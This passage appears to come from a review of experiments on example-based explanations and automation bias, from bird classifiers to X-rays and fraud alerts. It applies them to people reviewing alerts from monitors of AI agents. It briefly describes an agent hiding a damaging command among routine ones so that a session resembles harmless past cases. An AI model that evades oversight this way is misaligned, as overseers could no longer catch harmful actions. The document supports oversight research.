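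*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested examples of this kind. About 60 participants saw each display. Each participant decided whether the AI's labels were right for 30 bird photographs, drawn from a set in which half of the labels were wrong. People who saw no explanation rejected 41.2% of the wrong labels, while those who saw up to five nearest neighbours from the predicted species rejected 33.2%.

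The classifier behind the neighbour display finds the 20 nearest training images and picks the most common species among them. The display showed only images of that species, so people could not see the neighbours from other species. They did see the share of neighbours that belonged to the chosen species, shown as a confidence percentage, and still accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels. A count of neighbours, like the score that van der Waa and colleagues describe, may therefore do little good if shown only as a percentage.

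The two groups judged different photographs, labelled by different classifiers, which could explain some of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment, with a single classifier, in which people did better with nearest neighbours than with no explanation.

### Marking the parts that match

The same experiment tested whether people do better when the display marks which parts of two images correspond. The more successful of its two methods, CHM-Corr, starts from the 50 nearest training images. It divides the new photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and finds the matching square in each of the 50 images, so that it compares, for example, a head with a head. It then leaves out the squares that seem unimportant, adds up the similarity of the five best-matching pairs, and re-ranks the 50 images by this total. The most common species among the top 20 becomes the AI's label. People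 saw the five nearest images of that species, with the five matching squares marked on each. Another group saw the same labels and images without the marks.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| Part-matched neighbours, no marks | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
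| Part-matched neighbours, marks | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

Nguyen and colleagues report the overall accuracy and most of the other percentages. The rest can be calculated from how often each group accepted a label, since half of the labels were wrong. d′ measures how well people tell right labels from wrong ones, and a more negative c means they accept labels more readily.

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison because only the marks differ. With the marks, people rejected many more of the wrong labels, and their overall accuracy rose by a statistically significant four points, but d′ did not change. The marks seem to have made people less willing to accept any label, right or wrong. This raised their accuracy because half of the labels were wrong and they had been accepting far too many. With the second matching method, the marks similarly raised the share of wrong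 labels that people rejected from 35.4% to 50.3%, while d′ went from 1.09 to 1.04.

Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation that fits. Some of the marked squares fell on the background or on uninformative parts of the bird, and this may have made people doubt the AI. If so, a company might get much the same benefit by telling reviewers how often the monitor's alerts turn out to be false. The experiment didn't include a condition like that. (Plain neighbours have the highest d′ in the table, but it deserves little weight. They came with a different classifier's mistakes, and d′ is unstable when people accept nearly everything.)

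The researchers calculated that the extra doubt would help in one realistic arrangement, where the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people judge the rest. The team would be 0.7 points less accurate than the AI alone with plain neighbours, but 0.8 points more accurate with marked parts.

But the marks made no significant difference on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things like dogs, tools and vehicles. People with no explanation scored highest, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those shown plain neighbours and 78.9% for those shown the better of the two marked displays. Again, each classifier had its own set of images.

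### More typical examples

Ford and Keane's experiment with Kannada numerals also kept to examples from the predicted class, but chose different ones. Their method, feature-guided neighbour selection, first uses LIME to find the patches of each training image that influence the program most, and collects the patches that recur across 1,000 images of a numeral. It then neutralises each patch in turn, measures how far the program's confidence changes, and discards patches that have little effect or duplicate others. Next it builds a prototype of the numeral by taking the median value of every pixel across its training images. Finally, it scores each training image by how far it differs from the prototype inside the chosen patches:

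L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N is the training image, P is the prototype, Mᵢ is a mask that keeps only patch i, and ρ is a weight, which Ford and Keane set to 1. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

This formula does not include the image that the person is judging. If the ranking covers the whole class, as Ford and Keane describe it, every image that the program classifies as a 4 gets the same three examples. The method is then much like showing class prototypes. In a sample of 100 test images, its examples were farther from the test image than ordinary nearest neighbours (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

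Typical examples seem to have helped people check the program. The 98 participants each saw 36 readings, half of them wrong. Those shown typical examples judged 70% of the readings correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 65% and 21% for those shown nearest neighbours. Together with the ratings described earlier, this suggests that typical examples made people better at telling right readings from wrong ones, whereas the marked squares mostly increased doubt.

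It is less clear that the method would work for alerts. Images of the same numeral share a basic shape, so an image misread as that numeral looks out of place beside typical examples. Ford and Keane warn that their prototypes may work less well on natural images, and harmful agent behaviour probably varies more than numerals or natural images do. A typical harmful deletion could make a harmless one look out of place beside it, but only if harmless deletions generally look different from harmful ones.

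### Adding the runner-up answers

A classifier's second and third choices are also useful for finding examples. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, take one example from each of the AI's most likely answers, which they call probable-class nearest neighbours. The method also uses these examples to improve the AI's own answer:

1. The classifier gives each of 200 bird species a confidence score, and the system keeps the ten highest.
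2. From each of those ten species, the system retrieves the training photograph closest to the new one.
3. A second network, the comparator, takes the new photograph together with each retrieved one and estimates, from 0 to 1, whether the two birds belong to the same species.
4. The system multiplies the classifier's confidence in each species by the comparator's estimate, and ranks the species again.
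5. The person sees the top label and one photograph from each of the five most likely species.

In one of the paper's examples, the bird is a lazuli bunting. The classifier gives 57% to indigo bunting, 24% to blue grosbeak and 16% to lazuli bunting. The comparator's estimates for the three are 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98. Multiplying each probability by the comparator's estimate gives about 0, 0.09 and 0.16, so lazuli bunting moves from third place to first.

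The comparator learns from pairs of photographs. Some pairs show the same species. In the others, the second photograph shows a species that the classifier rates as likely for the first, so the comparator has to learn the small differences between lookalikes. It raised the accuracy of a good classifier from 85.8% to 88.6% and that of a weaker one from 63.0% to 74.5%. When the different-species pairs used randomly chosen species instead, the good classifier reached only 86.6%.

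Cosine similarity was much worse than the comparator at separating the likely species. When the researchers ranked the species by cosine similarity alone, using the classifier's own features, the top answer was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 87.7% when they used the comparator alone. A system that retrieves past alerts by cosine similarity could have the same weakness.

The researchers tested the display on 60 volunteers from their university. 33 volunteers saw five photographs from the top species, and 27 saw one photograph from each of the top five species. Each volunteer judged whether the AI's label was right for 30 birds, about half of which the AI had mislabelled.

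| | Top species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| All labels accepted | 85.15% | 64.81% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| c | −1.05 | −0.43 |

The ten-point gain in accuracy is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. With examples from the top species only, people accepted 85.15% of all labels and did little better than a coin toss. (*PCNN* also cites 81.5% from the 2022 experiment as the rate at which people accepted wrong labels. That figure covers right and wrong labels together, and the rate for wrong ones was 66.8%.)

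Unlike the marked squares, the rival species improved people's ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, probably because the display usually contained the right answer. The good classifier's first choice was right 85.9% of the time, and one of its first five choices was right 97.5% of the time, so the true species was among the next four choices in about 82% of its mistakes. However, most of the extra rejections of wrong labels came from people doubting labels more in general. If only c had changed and d′ had stayed at 0.58, people would have rejected about 45% of the wrong labels, which accounts for most of the rise from 22% to 49%.

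Every group in this experiment got an explanation. In the 2022 experiment, people with no explanation scored 65.5% on a similar task, about the same as people shown the five likely species in this one. The comparison is rough, because the earlier participants had passed a screening test and saw six pictures of the predicted species before each item. Still, rival examples may mainly undo the harm that one-sided examples cause.

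Examples from rival classes don't always help, either. Wang and Yin's participants also saw one example from each class, and the examples did not improve their judgement of when to trust the AI. None of these experiments showed participants examples from rival classes and also told them which of those examples the AI had got wrong.

If a monitor only flags or clears, a display with examples of both outcomes always includes the right answer. Whether this would help reviewers depends heavily on how often the monitor is right. In normal use, the improved bird classifier is right 88.6% of the time. If people kept accepting and rejecting labels at the rates in the table, they would judge 83% of its labels correctly with one-sided examples and only 76% with rival examples, because they would reject more of the right labels. Rival examples would give better results if the AI were right less than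 about 71% of the time. At the same rates, if only 20% of alerts were true, reviewers would judge 55% of all alerts correctly with rival examples and 36% with one-sided ones.

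## Spinal X-rays: deciding first, then seeing a similar case for each answer

Even with the best displays in the bird experiments, people accepted about half of the AI's wrong labels, and they saw each label before forming their own view. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, tried a different order with doctors looking for fractures in spinal X-rays. The doctors decided first, then saw similar past X-rays with and without fractures, and never saw an AI verdict. This is close to showing a reviewer one flagged and one cleared precedent. The doctors' accuracy rose by two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

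### Errors that come with an automated aid

Having people decide first is meant to counter automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known test of this bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report written for NASA.

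Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation on another six.

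An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it. People with the aid missed the six unreported events 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation from the aid. People with the aid followed the six wrong recommendations 65% of the time, although their instruments showed the opposite, and nearly a quarter of these people followed all six.

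In AI monitoring, an omission error occurs when the monitor clears a harmful item and nobody else catches it. A reviewer who upholds a false alert makes a commission error. Explanations attached to alerts can reduce commission errors but not omission errors.

The aid was still useful on average. People who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They handled about 11 more correctly among the 88 events the aid reported properly, and about six fewer among the other 12.

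Participants made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Those who thought it gave more wrong recommendations made fewer errors of both kinds. Participants who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task made more errors, and that feeling is probably hard to avoid when a monitor reads everything first.

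A second experiment tested four remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. It made no significant difference to either kind of error to have a second person watch the instruments, add the word "Verify" to every recommendation, or tell people in training that they must check each one. Teaching people about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unreported events.

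Professionals make commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which an alerting system falsely announced an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. Reviewers of alerts have more reason to skip checking, because checking a 200-step agent transcript takes much longer than glancing at a gauge.

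### Recording a judgement before the verdict

If the verdict pulls people towards it, we can ask for their judgement before they see it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for people who oversee agents. They argue that it prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record the company can audit.

One study they cite, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), was an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

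Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: deciding alone before seeing the suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to see it. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that encourage thought |
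|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra thought clearly reduced over-reliance. But when the AI was wrong, people who used these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Although they caught more of the AI's mistakes, their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Judging from the totals, they were right on roughly 67% of the questions that the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestions immediately.

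The experiment is limited evidence for deciding first, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences among them. Making people wait may work just as well as making them commit to an answer.

People also found the thoughtful designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average they trusted and preferred them slightly less, though not significantly. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit varied between people. Among those who said they enjoy mental effort, the share of wrong suggestions followed fell from 77% to 57%, and this group liked the thoughtful designs significantly less. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance.

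Deciding first is harder to arrange for alerts than for meals, because a reviewer who receives only flagged items knows the monitor's verdict before opening one. To hide the verdict, a company would have to mix in items the monitor had cleared and reveal which ones were flagged only after the reviewer had answered. Reviewers would have more items to check, but they would also find some harmful items the monitor had missed.

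A system can also use a person's recorded judgement to tailor the explanation it shows next. In one condition of *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first and then saw an explanation that compared the AI's choice with their own. Cabitza and colleagues used the first answer to choose which past cases to show.

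### Sixteen doctors and eighteen X-rays

Ten of the doctors were specialists in spinal surgery or related orthopaedic work, and six were residents still in specialist training. Each read the same 18 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. For each one, the doctor recorded whether there was a fracture, how difficult the case was and how confident they were. The system then used cosine similarity to find three past X-rays, which it showed with their confirmed diagnoses. Two were the closest matches with the diagnosis the doctor had just given, and one was the closest match with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer, rated their confidence again and rated how useful the cases had been.

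The display therefore always contained two cases that supported the doctor's first answer and one that opposed it. Unlike a full precedent, the cases did not include the AI's earlier verdict, so the doctors could compare only the images and diagnoses, and could not look for signs that an AI had gone wrong on similar X-rays.

| | Right at first | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Right at the end |
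|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 180 decisions | 137 | 10 | 2 | 145 |
| Residents, 108 decisions | 90 | 1 | 3 | 88 |
| All, 288 decisions | 227 | 11 | 5 | 233 |

The bottom row comes from Cabitza and colleagues, and the split between specialists and residents is calculated from their percentages. Overall accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% (p = 0.53). Their test treats the first and final answers as if they came from separate groups. A test that uses only the 16 changed answers is more suitable, but it also finds no significant difference between the eleven good changes and the five bad ones (p = 0.21). Cabitza and colleagues also report a significant benefit measured as an odds ratio, but the usual formula applied to their counts gives a range of 0.76 to 1.71, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

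Most of the small gain came from fewer false alarms. The doctors wrongly reported fractures in 42 of the 144 readings of unfractured spines, down from 47, and missed 13 fractures instead of 14. If we count a correctly reported fracture as a hit, d′ rose from 1.75 to 1.89, while c barely changed (−0.42 to −0.40). If a larger study found the same result, this would be a better kind of improvement than the general increase in doubt that marked squares produced in the bird experiment.

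The cases rarely changed anyone's mind. Of the 61 wrong first answers, 50 stayed wrong. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and here two of the three cases always gave them a reason to. Deciding first protects reviewers from the monitor's mistakes, but it may make their own harder to correct.

### Confidence and misleading cases

In most cases the doctors' confidence changed little or not at all, and the overall rise was not significant. When it did change, it rose about twice as often as it fell (66% against 34%). Cabitza and colleagues treat this as a good sign, but it may not be. Doctors who were wrong got the same two supporting cases as doctors who were right, so if the cases raised confidence, they could have raised it in wrong answers too.

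The usefulness ratings are also a poor guide to whether the cases helped. The residents rated the cases significantly more useful than the specialists did, but corrected only one of their 18 initial mistakes and made three new ones. The specialists corrected 10 of their 43 and made two new ones.

Two orthopaedic surgeons on the research team looked at individual X-rays to see when the similar past X-rays helped. In two difficult cases, the system found a past X-ray with the same kind of break at the upper front corner of a vertebra, which pointed to the right diagnosis. For a third X-ray, whose fracture was hard to see on a plain image, the closest matches were spines without fractures. For a fourth, which showed an unfractured spine, the closest match was a fractured one. The surgeons thought the matches in these last two cases could mislead a doctor. They considered a missed fracture worse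 than a false alarm because it may go untreated, whereas a false alarm leads to another scan.

The missed fracture is worrying for agent monitoring, because a session in which an agent hides one damaging command among routine ones would probably resemble many harmless past cases. Showing the most similar case from each outcome guarantees that the reviewer sees a harmful one, but the harmless one may look much more like the session under review.

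### Three changes made together

Cabitza and colleagues changed the order of the steps, supplied cases for both answers and left out any verdict. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell which of these changes mattered, or whether any did. Some doctors might have changed their answers just because they looked at the X-ray again. A group that reconsidered without new information would show how often that happens. Another group could see only cases that matched their first answer, and a third could see the same three cases followed by an AI verdict.

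The last comparison is especially relevant to monitors because reviewers will usually learn the monitor's verdict eventually, even if a company delays showing it. The doctors never saw a verdict, so the experiment does not show whether paired cases help people resist a wrong one.

The study also included far too few decisions. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 6,000 decisions, roughly twenty times as many as they had. Everyone also read the same 18 X-rays, so one very helpful or very misleading similar case could account for several of the 16 changes. The specialists' result looks stronger, with ten good changes and two bad ones (p = 0.04), but they were the better-performing group, and the overall result was unclear.

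A later experiment from the same group, *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to the difference between specialists and residents. Clinicians saw contrasting explanations for competing diagnoses. Experienced users became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), while less experienced users benefited less. Cabitza and colleagues suggest the extra mental effort may have been too much for them. The result concerns one type of user on one type of case and only just reaches significance, so it justifies little more than testing reviewers of different experience separately.

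### Fifty neighbours, singly and together

The X-ray display always had the same mix of outcomes, so reviewers couldn't see how common fractures were among similar cases. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface that shows how common each outcome is among similar cases. It was built for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The AI sorted single heartbeats into one normal class and three abnormal ones.

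For each heartbeat, the interface finds the 50 nearest neighbours in the training data by comparing activity in the AI's last hidden layer. A bar chart shows how many belong to each class. Beside it, a row of 50 coloured dots shows the neighbours in order of similarity, and selecting dots overlays their traces. If 30 neighbours belong to one class and 20 to another, for example, a user can check which are closest and compare traces to see how the two groups differ.

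Suresh and colleagues tested it with 11 physicians and three final-year medical students, who thought aloud. For comparison, each participant also used a display with the AI's prediction, its probability and the parts of the trace that LIME identified as important. The AI was wrong on four of the 12 heartbeats in each condition.

| Share of predictions that participants agreed with | Highlights | Neighbours |
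|---|---|---|
| AI right | 64% | 70% |
| AI wrong | 73% | 48% |

Participants agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with right ones when they saw the highlights, but agreed with right predictions more often when they saw neighbours. Suresh and colleagues give no significance test, but the 25-point difference between the displays in agreement with wrong predictions is about two and a half times its standard error if we treat the two conditions as separate groups. That difference rests on only four wrong predictions per display. Participants who withheld agreement had not always caught the mistake. They often wanted more information about the patient before deciding, which may be the right response for a reviewer who can investigate further.

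The recordings suggest why the neighbours helped. With the highlights, seven participants leaned towards the right answer and then persuaded themselves otherwise. One began to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the AI had labelled it normal, and found features of the trace to justify that label. With the neighbours, a participant looked at a heartbeat that the AI had labelled normal because most of its neighbours were normal. Those normal neighbours had a small bump called a P-wave, but the new heartbeat and the abnormal neighbours did not, so the participant correctly called the heartbeat abnormal.

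That comparison required medical knowledge. The bar chart alone pointed to the wrong answer, and in the bird experiments a percentage based on neighbours did not stop people from accepting wrong labels. Being able to examine individual cases, including those that disagree with the majority, may matter more than the count.

Suresh and colleagues also found that some nearly identical heartbeats had different labels because the physicians who labelled them had seen the beats before and after, which the interface did not show. This confused participants. A case file of alerts could have the same problem, since investigators may know things that are missing from the agent's transcript, such as a developer's verbal permission. Each precedent therefore needs to include the reason for its outcome as well as the outcome.

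The other problem was that one abnormal class made up only 2.7% of the training data, which left too few good matches to fill the list of neighbours. The AI correctly identified about 70% of that class's heartbeats, compared with 99.6% of normal ones. Participants noticed that some neighbours looked wrong but didn't consider that the data might contain few better ones. Confirmed harmful actions by agents may be rarer still. A display could show reviewers how many past cases of each outcome it searched, so that they can judge whether a poor match is the best available.

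### Whether reviewers keep their skills

All these experiments measured people over a short period. The ECG sessions, for example, averaged 52 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that longer use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The better a system works, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

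They cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence that exposure to AI can erode skill. They also cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity, and reports from software developers who struggle to stay attentive while supervising coding agents. In one study they describe, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

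This evidence makes the argument plausible but doesn't establish it for people who review alerts. The essay writers were using AI to do a task, not checking its work. The developers' shortcuts show that oversight can be poor, but not that it was once better. The study of doctors was observational, so it can't rule out that other changes over the same period caused the result. Cabitza and colleagues, who designed their display partly to prevent the loss of skill, say that the idea is "still in need of strong empirical confirmation".

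Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas with an agent the person must authorise actions while following a plan with many steps. That shows why supervising agents is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations won't be enough, because using the explanations takes the same skills that are at risk. With the ECG interface, for example, somebody who no longer recognised a P-wave could still read the bar chart, but relying on it would have led them to the wrong answer.

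Precedents might help reviewers keep those skills. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists lack of feedback, reduced practice and automation bias among the causes of lost expertise. A reviewer who decides first and then sees the confirmed outcomes of similar cases gets both practice and feedback. But this feedback is less informative than learning how the present case turned out, so a company would also need to tell reviewers the results of their own past decisions.

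Mitchell and colleagues recommend having overseers regularly work without AI assistance, rotating them between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether they catch them. The company could also hide the monitor's verdict until reviewers have recorded a first answer, and later check those answers against confirmed outcomes to see whether reviewers' unaided accuracy is falling.

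## Fraud and security alerts: do analysts gain from similar past alerts?

Fraud and security analysts already review queues of automated alerts, many of them false, so their work is the closest established match to reviewing an AI monitor's alerts. Nobody appears to have measured whether seeing similar past alerts helps these analysts make better decisions, though four fraud analysts at a bank rated such a display as useful. Trials with working analysts have tested only feature attributions, which made the analysts more confident but no more accurate. Similar past alerts also have a limit, because security research has found that some attack alerts are identical to harmless ones.

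### Attributions as a check on alerts

Most of this research uses SHAP, an attribution method that divides a model's score among the features of the input. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a fraud model gives the average payment a score of 10. Knowing only this payment's amount would raise the score to 30, knowing only its country would raise it to 20, and knowing both raises it to 60. The amount adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. The country's SHAP value, calculated the same way, is 20. The two values add up to the 50-point difference between this payment's score and the average payment's.

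Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP values help people tell true alerts from false ones. Their participants were mostly students. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates each judged ten alerts, which were census profiles of people whom a random forest had predicted to earn over $50,000. They judged each alert from five facts and the model's confidence, then again with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them (p = 0.35). A follow-up test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more, although it treated 978 pairs of answers as independent when each student gave about ten. In a separate round, SHAP values did not meaningfully change the mental effort students reported.

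The students had already answered once, so they may have stuck to their first judgement. The second experiment avoided this by giving 57 people, mostly graduate students, some alerts with SHAP values and different ones without. The alerts were predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics. Accuracy and effort again did not differ significantly, but the estimates were much less precise than in the first experiment.

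Seeing SHAP values changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. Noticing more facts doesn't seem to have made people better at spotting false alerts.

### Finding alerts that the model scored for similar reasons

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, tried similar past transactions instead. They point out that a model can treat two similar transactions very differently. If a decision tree first asks whether the amount exceeds $10,000, payments of $9,990 and $10,010 go down different branches, and the model's success with one says little about the other. They therefore also compared transactions by their SHAP values. The method works as follows:

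1. The system stores past transactions with known outcomes and computes SHAP values for each.
2. When a new alert arrives, the system computes its SHAP values too.
3. It measures the distance from the alert to every stored transaction and retrieves the k nearest. The analyst chooses k.
4. It plots the alert and its neighbours as points, placing similar transactions close together. Colours show which neighbours turned out to be fraud.
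5. The analyst uses the neighbours to judge how far to trust the alert. If the model flagged many of the closest ones and they turned out to be legitimate, this alert is more likely to be false.

The distance between transactions a and b is

d(a, b) = √ Σⱼ wⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)²

where aⱼ and bⱼ are either raw feature values or SHAP values, and wⱼ is the weight on feature j. The payment in the earlier example had SHAP values of 30 and 20. With equal weights, a stored payment with values of 28 and 22 is at a distance of about 2.8, even if its amount and country were quite different. One with values of 5 and 45 is at a distance of about 35. Weerts and colleagues compared this measure with three that use raw features: one with equal weights, one that weights features by their average importance to the model, and one that weights them by their importance to the present alert.

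For the main evaluation, they replaced the analyst with a formula:

c = Σⱼ (yⱼ / dⱼ) / Σⱼ (1 / dⱼ)

Here yⱼ is 1 if neighbour j was a true positive case, such as a fraud, and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is its distance from the alert. The score c is the share of neighbours that were true positive cases, with closer neighbours counting for more. The researchers tested whether c ranked true alerts above false ones better than the model's own confidence did. It mostly did on a Dutch bank's fraud data and on two of three public data sets, but it did worse on average on the third, which contained census incomes. Using distances between SHAP values gave the best results on every data set but one. Counting neighbours without weighting them by distance always gave the worst results.

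On the fraud data, the formula typically needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model's confidence. The outcomes of only two or three precedents, as displayed in the income and X-ray studies, may therefore give an analyst less information than the confidence score already on the screen. A short display could still help in ways the formula can't measure, for example by showing that the model was wrong about a near-identical case or by prompting the analyst to check a particular fact.

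The simulation shows that the neighbours contain useful information, but not that analysts would use it well. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers have done little to check simulated user studies against real-world use.

Only four people, all fraud analysts at Rabobank, tried the display. They rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 and gave it 5.96 on what appears to be the survey's ease-of-use scale. Nobody measured their accuracy or speed. Their dashboard also showed the model's confidence and a SHAP chart, so the ratings don't reflect the similar past alerts alone. Ratings can also be misleading, as the residents' ratings were in the X-ray study.

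Weerts and colleagues point out that fraud schemes change, so old cases in the case file may be less relevant, and they suggest showing each case's age. They also point out that in areas such as money laundering, many past cases have no verified outcome, and the display should mark these clearly. They don't discuss the effect of including the model's training data in the case file. The model is a random forest, which is usually more accurate on its training data than on new cases, so displaying its verdicts on the training cases would make it look too reliable.

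### Trials with working fraud analysts

The strongest trial with professionals is in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). Three fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a retailer's model was unsure about, about 15% of which were fraudulent. They could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst. They reviewed 500 purchases with each of seven displays. Three displays used real attribution methods, including TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP. Two were placebos, one highlighting random features and the other highlighting irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase time.

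| Display | Revenue lost | Time per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Data and model's score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% |
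| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. Approving a fraudulent purchase cost three times its value, and declining a legitimate one cost 0.8 times its value. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any of the displays.

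None of the attribution methods significantly improved any measure over the score alone, and analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The score saved 28 seconds per decision compared with purchase data alone. About 22 of those seconds came from analysts escalating less often, since each escalation added ten minutes to the total.

Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone but about 39% with the attributions. With roughly 75 frauds per display, the difference could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the content of the explanations probably didn't cause it, because analysts did no better with the placebos. They also saw the displays in a fixed order, so they may have become more willing to approve purchases as the experiment went on.

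The attributions did make analysts feel more certain. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with real attributions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 3,735 reviews of fraud and other risk cases by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The study compared eight versions of the calculation behind SHAP. None reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%.

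Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard technical measures of an explanation's quality did not predict whether people would find it clear. That finding is a reason for caution about *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025), which supports attributions for security alerts by showing that they match the features analysts consider important. Analysts may agree with an explanation without making better decisions with it.

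An earlier trial with the same three fraud analysts seems more favourable to attributions, though their gain in accuracy over the model's score alone was not significant. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half of the purchases were fraudulent. Accuracy was 62% with purchase data alone, 51% with the model's score added, and 57% to 60% with the score and attributions.

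The ranking also depends on how common fraud is. If only 15% of purchases had been fraudulent and the analysts had made errors at the same rates, they would have been correct about 77% of the time with data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with attributions. Attributions would then have ranked first instead of second.

Neither trial tested showing analysts past cases, though the analysts asked for something similar. In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, they said they wanted to see how the highlighted features fitted their team's past decisions and how accurate the explanations had been on earlier purchases. The researchers suggest testing example-based methods in future.

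### Attack alerts identical to harmless ones

Past cases can help only if similar alerts tend to have similar outcomes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often this fails for security alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, and had language-model agents decide whether to close each alert or escalate it to a human analyst. The agents started with only the alert but could search the surrounding logs. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. The researchers tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Even the best design missed 40% of the attack alerts.

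The researchers checked whether some attacks were impossible to recognise from the alert itself. For the log line behind each attack alert, they searched the replayed data for a line that had the opposite label but was identical apart from the timestamp and process number. They found a match for 3 of the 225 attack alerts, including 2 (8%) of the 26 attacks that all five agents missed.

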